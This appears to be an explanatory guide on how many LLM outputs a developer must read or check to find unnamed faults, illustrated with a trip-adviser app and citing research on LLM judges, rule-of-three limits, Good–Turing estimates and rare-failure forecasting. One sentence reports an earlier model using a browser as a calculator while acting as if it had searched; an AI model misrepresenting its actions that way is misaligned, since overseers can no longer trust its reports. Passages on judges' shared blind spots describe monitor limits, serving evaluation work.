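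*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports a real example with similar proportions. A judge checked 855 cases for breaches of confidentiality by AI agents. It caught 61 of the 62 breaches but wrongly flagged 95 of the other 793 cases, or 12%. A person reading only the flagged cases would have read 156 instead of 855. If only 1% of cases had been breaches, the same error rates would have meant reading about 128 cases per 1,000 to find ten breaches.

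### How good judges are at checking a named requirement

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave 18 models 2,458 checks. In each check, the judge decided whether a long output met one requirement. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of satisfied requirements that the judge accepts and the share of violated ones that it rejects. On research reports, the best judge scored 94.7% and human annotators scored 94.5%. On transcripts of coding agents, the best judge scored 89.4% and human annotators scored 90.5%.

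The score for research reports is close to the 90% and 5% in the example. A judge that missed 5.3% of violations and wrongly flagged 5.3% of compliant itineraries would leave 62 of the 1,000 itineraries to read. Peng and colleagues first removed requirements that were subjective, that combined several conditions or that depended on missing information, so a developer with vaguely worded requirements should expect lower accuracy. They also found that checking several requirements at once saved money but reduced accuracy.

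A judge's errors may run mostly in one direction, which an overall accuracy figure does not show. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. The judge was wrong in 4.7% of its verdicts. It accepted 10.4% of the absent points but rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. At these rates, a judge would flag only about ten of the 1,000 itineraries for a person to read, nine of them real violations, but would miss about one violation in ten.

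The missing points in Zhu's test were often hard to spot because a sentence on a related subject had usually replaced them. A judge might similarly mistake advice to keep a passport safe for advice about visas. Five of the 130 points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Zhu recommends reporting both error rates for each item on a checklist, which for the trip adviser means measuring them separately for visas and for weather.

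For a conditional requirement, the judge also has to decide whether the requirement applies. Yang and colleagues made this the first step of the judge's written plan. A judge that skips this step may flag every domestic trip for not mentioning visas, and those false alarms would far outnumber the real violations.

Adding a second judge helps less when both judges tend to miss the same violations. If two judges each missed 10% of violations independently, only 1% would get past both. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports three language models' verdicts on 84 errors that a specialised checking model had made with high confidence. Of the 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 predicted by the paper's baseline. If a second judge repeated the first one's misses that often, the two together would still miss nearly 9% of violations. These were the specialised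 model's most confident errors, so ordinary ones may overlap less. Where all four models disagreed with the human label, the label itself may sometimes have been questionable.

### Asking a model to find unnamed faults

A developer who hasn't thought of visas can still ask a judge what is wrong with an itinerary, but this is much harder for the judge than checking for visas. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three judges that looked for faults in model answers without seeing the source material. They found about 70% of the known faults, but the reported scores imply that only about one in eight or nine of the faults they raised was real. The judges did considerably better when they could see the source, although false alarms remained common.

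If a judge complains about nearly every itinerary, its flags barely reduce the number a person must read, but the developer can read the complaints instead. Suppose 10% of 100 itineraries omit the entry rules and the judge points out 70% of those omissions. The same complaint then appears about seven times, while many of the false alarms will presumably be about different things. A model can group similar complaints, and a person can decide which groups describe real requirements. This is essentially the error analysis that Yang and colleagues used. Once a requirement has been named, a judge can check for it with the much higher accuracy that Peng and colleagues measured.

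The judge also needs something to compare the output with. For the trip adviser, that might be official entry rules, a map and a weather forecast for the dates. But a developer who supplies the entry rules has probably already thought of visas. A general travel guide would depend less on the developer's foresight and might prompt the judge to raise subjects the developer hadn't considered.

### Using disagreement as a warning sign

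Running the same request several times might reveal what an underspecified prompt leaves open, without anyone having to name the requirement in advance. If three of five itineraries for China explain the visa rules and two don't, a reader may notice the difference, even if they wouldn't have noticed that the rules were absent from a single itinerary. A model can also compare the five and list the differences.

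The method works only if the model's behaviour varies between runs. If each run on a relevant request independently breaks the requirement with probability *v*, the chance that *k* runs include at least one good and one bad reply is 1 − *v*^*k* − (1 − *v*)^*k*.

| Violation rate *v* | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 65% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Itineraries are most likely to disagree when the model breaks the requirement about half the time. If the model always leaves out the visa rules, the itineraries all agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the violation that harms the most travellers.

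Research on program code provides evidence for the method. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous instructions increased variation both between a model's attempts at the same task and between models. It recommends that developers generate several solutions and treat differences as a sign of ambiguity. Similarly, Richter and Papadakis found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that inconsistency was 2.79 times as high on average when the instructions lacked information.

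The average hides many cases in which a model makes the same mistake every time. In one set of simple programming exercises, between 23% and 55% of the underspecified versions led a model to the same wrong interpretation in all ten attempts. One exercise, which was ambiguous in its original form, asked for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Its author wanted the largest whole number, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, so a developer comparing the attempts would have seen no disagreement.

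Running the model more often helps only slowly. Richter and Papadakis calculate that about 300 attempts are necessary to be 95% confident that less than 1% of further attempts would show another interpretation. The same calculation gives 299 outputs for a discovery rate of 0.01, where the event counted is a noticed violation instead of a different interpretation. For 378 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they put the cost of 300 attempts each at over $391, compared with about $13 for ten attempts each. If the model always chooses the same interpretation, even 300 attempts would not reveal another.

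They also simulated an assistant that asks the user a question whenever its attempts disagree. On ambiguous exercises, this raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% it achieved with the original instructions. Sometimes the attempts differed on a minor point but were all wrong on a major one, so the assistant asked only about the minor point and then produced the wrong program. A developer comparing itineraries could make the same mistake by deciding whether to include restaurant prices without noticing that every version omits the visa rules.

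The researchers deliberately created most of these gaps in short exercises, and the effect varied. On harder competition problems, removing information hardly changed how often the models agreed on a wrong answer. But *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found a similar pattern outside programming. Models often picked one reading of an ambiguous question and answered it consistently, and they almost never asked what the user meant. Measures of uncertainty were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the models simply got wrong.

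A difference between two replies to the same request is therefore worth a few minutes' attention, but agreement is no reason to stop looking. Changing the prompt slightly may expose gaps that repeated runs don't, because Yang and colleagues found that how a model handled unstated requirements changed with the other instructions in the prompt. A developer who keeps the replies from an earlier version of the prompt can compare them with the new ones without generating extra outputs.

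## Deciding when to stop reading and what a clean sample shows

A developer who has read a batch of itineraries and found nothing wrong must decide whether to launch the trip adviser or keep reading. The sample-size formula gives the number of outputs to read for a given discovery rate. After a clean batch, the developer knows how many outputs they have read and wants to know how high the discovery rate could still be.

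### What a clean sample rules out

If the discovery rate is *q*, the chance that *n* outputs reveal nothing is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The higher *q* is, the less likely a clean sample becomes, so the developer can look for the rate at which one would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

If a reader finds no violations in *n* outputs, *q* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This rule of three uses the same small-*q* approximation as the 3/*q* shortcut. The exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is better for small samples.

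| Clean outputs | Rule of three, 3/*n* | Exact limit on *q* | Limit on the share of bad outputs if the reader notices half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% | none |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 52% |
| 29 | 10% | 9.8% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 2% |

A 95% confidence level means that if *q* were above the limit, fewer than 5% of samples of that size would be clean. The probability that *q* is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand.

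The rule became known through medicine. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial that found no major side effects and an airline that had never had a fatal accident.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, introduced the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They collected published series of gall bladder and appendix removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. By the rule of three, a 12% limit corresponds to about 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues considered it premature or even irresponsible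 to recommend an operation based on one such series.

For the trip adviser, 29 clean itineraries are compatible with a discovery rate of up to 10%, and 100 with a rate of up to 3%. If the reader found no faults of any kind, the limit applies to all missing requirements together, because it covers every output in which the reader would have recognised a fault.

A clean sample doesn't rule out faults the reader would have missed. If the reader notices only half of all faults, up to 6% of outputs could still be bad after 100 clean itineraries. If every bad output is a foreign trip without entry rules, and a fifth of customers go abroad, the model could be omitting the rules on 30% of foreign trips.

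### How a prior belief changes the answer

Suppose two developers each read 29 outputs and find nothing. Both believe that the prompt either is fine or omits a requirement with a discovery rate of 0.05. If it does omit one, a developer reading 29 outputs would miss it 23% of the time.

The first developer initially thought an omission 50% likely. Of 100 such prompts, 50 would have no omission and about 11 of the other 50 would still produce a clean sample, so the chance of an omission is now 11 in 61, or 18%. The second developer initially thought an omission 80% likely. Of 100 such prompts, 20 would have no omission and about 18 of the other 80 would still produce a clean sample, so the chance is still 18 in 38, or 47%. The second developer's initial estimate seems more realistic for a prompt that nobody has checked for conditional requirements.

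A prior belief can also make a small clean sample more reassuring. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. An old contrast agent, which doctors give to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167. Under the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, 12 times that of the old one.

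Winkler and colleagues instead started from the belief that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, with only a 5% chance of being more than five times as risky. This belief is mathematically equivalent to having already seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 new patients gives 0.042 reactions in 195 patients, or an average risk of 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.11%.

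This result depends heavily on the starting belief. Even among the priors statisticians use to represent no information, the upper limit for 167 patients varied from almost zero to 1.8%. A developer who uses a prior should therefore base it on something measured, such as how often the same model breaks similar requirements.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit as a best guess. Suppose the trip adviser's old prompt produces a bad itinerary 2% of the time, and a new prompt has produced 30 good itineraries and no bad ones. If we took the new prompt's upper limit of 10% as its failure rate, we would favour keeping the old prompt. But the sample contains no evidence that the new prompt is worse, and is only too small to rule that out.

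### Reading until nothing new appears

Some practitioners set no confidence level and stop when they no longer learn anything from reading. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend a version of this for developers building an eval, a repeatable test of an AI application. The developer starts with 100 varied traces, each a complete record of one user's session, and reads at least the first 30 without help, noting anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view.

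After reading the first 30 traces, the developer asks a coding agent to search the rest for similar problems and checks each suggestion. Husain and Shankar keep the agent out of the first 30 because its guesses could bias the reader, who might then miss faults that only someone who knows the product would recognize. The developer continues reviewing traces until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the descriptions of known ones. Qualitative researchers call this point *theoretical saturation*. Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing at least 100 traces, and more if the developer is still learning from them.

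At three minutes per itinerary, 100 take five hours. The formula gives the chance of discovery at each stage, assuming a random sample:

| Discovery rate *q* | After the first 30 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.03 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 3% | 10% |

This procedure is far better than reading three or four examples, and it will reveal nearly every fault that the reader would notice in at least one output in 30. Choosing varied traces should improve the chances of finding faults that depend on unusual requests. But the procedure will usually miss a fault that appears once in 1,000 outputs.

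The agent is better at finding more cases of known faults than at finding new ones. If the first 30 itineraries all include park rules, the agent has no example of their omission to match. A developer who then reads only the agent's suggestions has roughly the chances in the middle column for any new kind of fault. Reading the other 70 traces in full avoids this.

Saturation is also weak evidence that the list of faults is complete. In the earlier example of a prompt that omits ten common requirements and ten rare ones, the developer has found about 16 of the 20 after reading 100 outputs. There is a 45% chance that the next 20 outputs will reveal none of the remaining four, so a developer who treats 20 outputs without a new fault as saturation could easily stop with a fifth of the list missing.

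Husain and Shankar don't specify how long the uneventful stretch should be. The rule of three suggests that 100 uneventful outputs are much more informative than 20, since the chance that the next output reveals something new could still be as high as 14% after 20 but only 3% after 100. A reader with many blind spots will also reach saturation sooner than a more observant one, because there are fewer things they can notice.

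### Estimating the chance of a new kind of fault

The faults a developer has already seen provide some information about those still hidden. If every kind of fault has appeared several times, few common kinds are probably left. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. The *Good–Turing estimate* expresses this as a number:

chance that the next output contains a new kind of fault ≈ *s*/*n*

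Here *s* is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of outputs. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes.

If the outputs already read are shuffled, each is equally likely to come last. The chance that the last one contains a kind of fault found in none of the others is therefore the share of outputs that contain such a fault. The next output the developer reads is in almost the same position, so this share estimates the chance that it will contain a new kind of fault.

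Suppose a developer reads 100 itineraries and finds at most one fault in each:

| What the reader found | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 80 |
| No entry rules | 9 |
| No weather warning | 5 |
| Stiff tone | 3 |
| Sights too far apart | 1 |
| Museum closed on the day of the visit | 1 |
| Restaurant over the user's budget | 1 |

Three kinds of fault have appeared exactly once in the 100 itineraries, so the chance that the next itinerary contains a new kind is about 3/100, or 3%. Clean itineraries count towards *n*. Counting only the 20 faulty ones gives 3/20, or 15%, which is the chance that the next *faulty* itinerary contains a new kind. The two figures agree, because a fifth of the itineraries are faulty and 15% of a fifth is 3%.

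If an output can contain several faults, *s* should be the number of outputs with at least one fault that no other output has. The developer also needs to record every sighting. A developer who recorded each kind of fault only the first time it appeared would have six kinds seen once each and an estimate of 6%.

Marcel Böhme introduced the estimate to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as a search for new species. He applied it to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make another program fail. The estimate gives the chance that the next input will discover something new, which helps testers judge the remaining risk. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no input has exposed an error, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next one will.

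To get that bound, a developer has to count situations rather than faults. If no faults turn up in 100 itineraries, counting faults makes *s* zero and gives a falsely reassuring estimate of 0%. But if 12 of the 100 requests each involve a situation that appears only once in the sample, such as a traveller with two passports or a guide dog, then about 12% of future requests will involve a situation the developer hasn't tested. This shows how much the sample leaves out, but it doesn't limit faults in familiar situations, where the model may fail only occasionally.

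In *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the estimate to the decision to release software. In fuzzing, how often a fault appears depends on the random inputs a machine generates, but if the data come from people trying an early version, *s*/*n* estimates the chance that the next user will meet a fault nobody has seen. They point out that public bug archives don't work for this, because people usually report a bug only once, however many users it affects.

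Their "upper bound" holds only on average. They simulated software with 20 equally common faults, where every observation was an encounter with one of them:

| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true chance of a new fault | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

With 25 encounters, the estimate fell below the truth in nearly half of the samples. A developer has only one sample, so the estimate gives little protection against underestimating. Clean outputs don't count as encounters in this simulation, so if a fifth of itineraries are faulty, a developer would have to read about 125 itineraries to get 25 encounters. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and mention published formulas for adding a safety margin.

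### Checking the result while still reading

A developer who keeps checking the numbers and stops as soon as they look good enough will be overconfident. Suppose 10% of itineraries contain a fault that the developer would notice. A planned sample of 29 has less than a 5% chance of being clean. If the developer instead responds to each fault with an instruction that has no effect and then restarts the count, the chance of getting 29 clean itineraries in a row within the first 100 is about 35%.

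The simplest protection is to choose the sample size before starting and read the whole sample. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a more flexible method. It calculates an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure after every output, with at least a 95% chance that all of these limits are correct. A developer can therefore stop whenever the limit is low enough.

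The stopping rule works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold, such as 10%. The gambler gains money on each output that shows no new kind of failure and loses money on each one that does. While the true chance is above 10%, the bets are unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below 10%. The full method combines many such gamblers who start betting at different times, because the early outputs usually reveal many new kinds of failure.

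Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. That is a large number for such a loose limit, but they had sorted the failures into 538 kinds, averaging fewer than two sessions each. A developer who groups faults more broadly will usually stop finding new kinds much sooner.

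They also tried using a cheap, imperfect labeller for most sessions and more reliable checks for a sample. One version reduced the number of reliable checks to 896 but needed 8,943 sessions. That would be worthwhile for a trip adviser, because generating an itinerary costs much less than having a person read it.

### From a hundred outputs to a million requests

If 1% of outputs contain a fault that a developer would notice, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. If the trip adviser then answers a million requests, about 10,000 of the answers will have the fault. For a fault in 0.1% of outputs, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of missing it, and about 1,000 of the million answers will have it.

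*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests models on a much larger scale. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then check the replies for misbehaviour. A developer with a log of customers' requests can do the same when changing a prompt or model.

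For one release, the researchers used about 700,000 replies. They assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could detect any kind that occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit of about one in 230,000 for the same sample, but it applies only if a single occurrence is enough for the audit to detect the misbehaviour.

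The audit found nothing new in that release. In a retrospective test, it would have caught an earlier model using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replaying conversations was less reliable for predicting how often known faults would occur. The worst prediction for the later release was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. Predictions about a trip adviser could be wrong for a similar reason if it were tested with out-of-date weather information.

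Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs in one conversation in ten million is unlikely to appear even in a test of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

### Forecasting faults too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tried to predict such faults from the requests that come closest to causing them. Two requests can both get a good reply the first time, even if one would get a bad reply once in 100 attempts and the other once in a million. The researchers measured the chance of a bad reply for each request in a test set, then used the ten highest values to predict the highest chance in a much larger set.

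Suppose a developer runs 1,000 travel requests many times each and has a judge look for dangerous suggestions. The developer finds that one request in 100 leads to a dangerous suggestion at least 0.1% of the time, and one in 1,000 does so at least 1% of the time. These chances are 10^−3 and 10^−2, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the requests become ten times rarer. The method assumes that the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold step. For one request in 10,000, the forecast is 10^−1.33, or 4.6%, and for one in 100,000 it is 10^−0.89, or 13%.

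The researchers transform each chance *p* into −log(−log *p*) and plot it against the logarithm of the share of requests with a higher chance. The ten highest points usually lie close to a straight line, and the researchers extend that line to larger numbers of requests.

The tests of the method included requests for harmful information. Across all sample sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest chance. When 900 requests were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the worst ones.

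A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it can still be enough to tell a developer whether a fault is likely to affect anyone. The method has several limits, however:

- It needs a named fault and an automatic way to recognise it, so it can't discover the visa rule.
- Jones and colleagues assumed that the test requests came from the same mix as real ones.
- They checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test set.
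- Measuring each request's chance can take hundreds of replies. The researchers often avoided this by calculating the probability of one particular reply directly, but a dangerous suggestion can take many forms.

Later work found a more serious problem. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and predicted how likely the worst prompt was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

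This can happen when a rare kind of request is missing from the test set. If one request in 5,000 concerns a winter climb, 1,000 test requests have an 82% chance of including none, and a line fitted to beach holidays and city breaks gives no information about climbing. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

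In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe version of the model to estimate the chance of a harmful reply to each request. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling requires. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change that chance by several orders of magnitude. A developer who has tested one wording therefore knows little about the others.

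### Setting the sample by the cost of a miss

Whether 100 clean outputs are enough depends on what happens if the developer is wrong. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that their estimate gives the same weight to a crash on the sign-in screen and a cosmetic glitch. The rule of three doesn't account for severity either, so the developer has to consider it separately.

One way is to set the smallest fault worth catching separately for each level of severity. The table does this for a million requests and assumes a reader who notices half of the violations. The second column gives limits that a travel company might choose.

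| Severity of the fault | Acceptable number of bad replies per million | Outputs to read for a 95% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly annoying, such as a stiff tone | 50,000 | 119 |
| Wastes an afternoon, such as a closed museum | 10,000 | 598 |
| Ruins the trip, such as a missing visa | 1,000 | 5,990 |
| Could injure somebody | 10 | about 600,000 |

A person can read enough outputs for the first row in about six hours and for the second in about 30. The third would take 300 hours, so the developer needs to either list possible faults of that severity and have a judge check for them, or concentrate on the trips where those faults are most likely. Reading random outputs is not a realistic safeguard for the fourth.

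If the developer can estimate the cost of launching with a fault, they can calculate when to stop reading. The value of reading another output is the chance that an undiscovered fault exists, multiplied by the discovery rate and by that cost. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a fault with *q* = 0.01 that would cost $20,000, and reading an itinerary costs $3. Reading the first itinerary is worth 0.2 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $40. After 100 clean itineraries, the chance that the fault exists has fallen to about 8%, and reading the next one is worth about $17. After 279 clean itineraries, reading another is worth less than the $3 it costs.

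The developer should stop after 35 clean itineraries if the fault would cost only $2,000, and after 509 if it would cost $200,000. Raising the cost from $20,000 to $200,000 less than doubles the reading, because each clean output lowers the probability that the fault exists. Rarer faults need much larger samples, as the table shows.

A developer can also limit the harm from a fault they failed to find. If the trip adviser answers only 1,000 requests in its first week, a fault in 1% of itineraries will reach about ten travellers, and the developer can read those 1,000 replies and any complaints before opening the service to everyone else.
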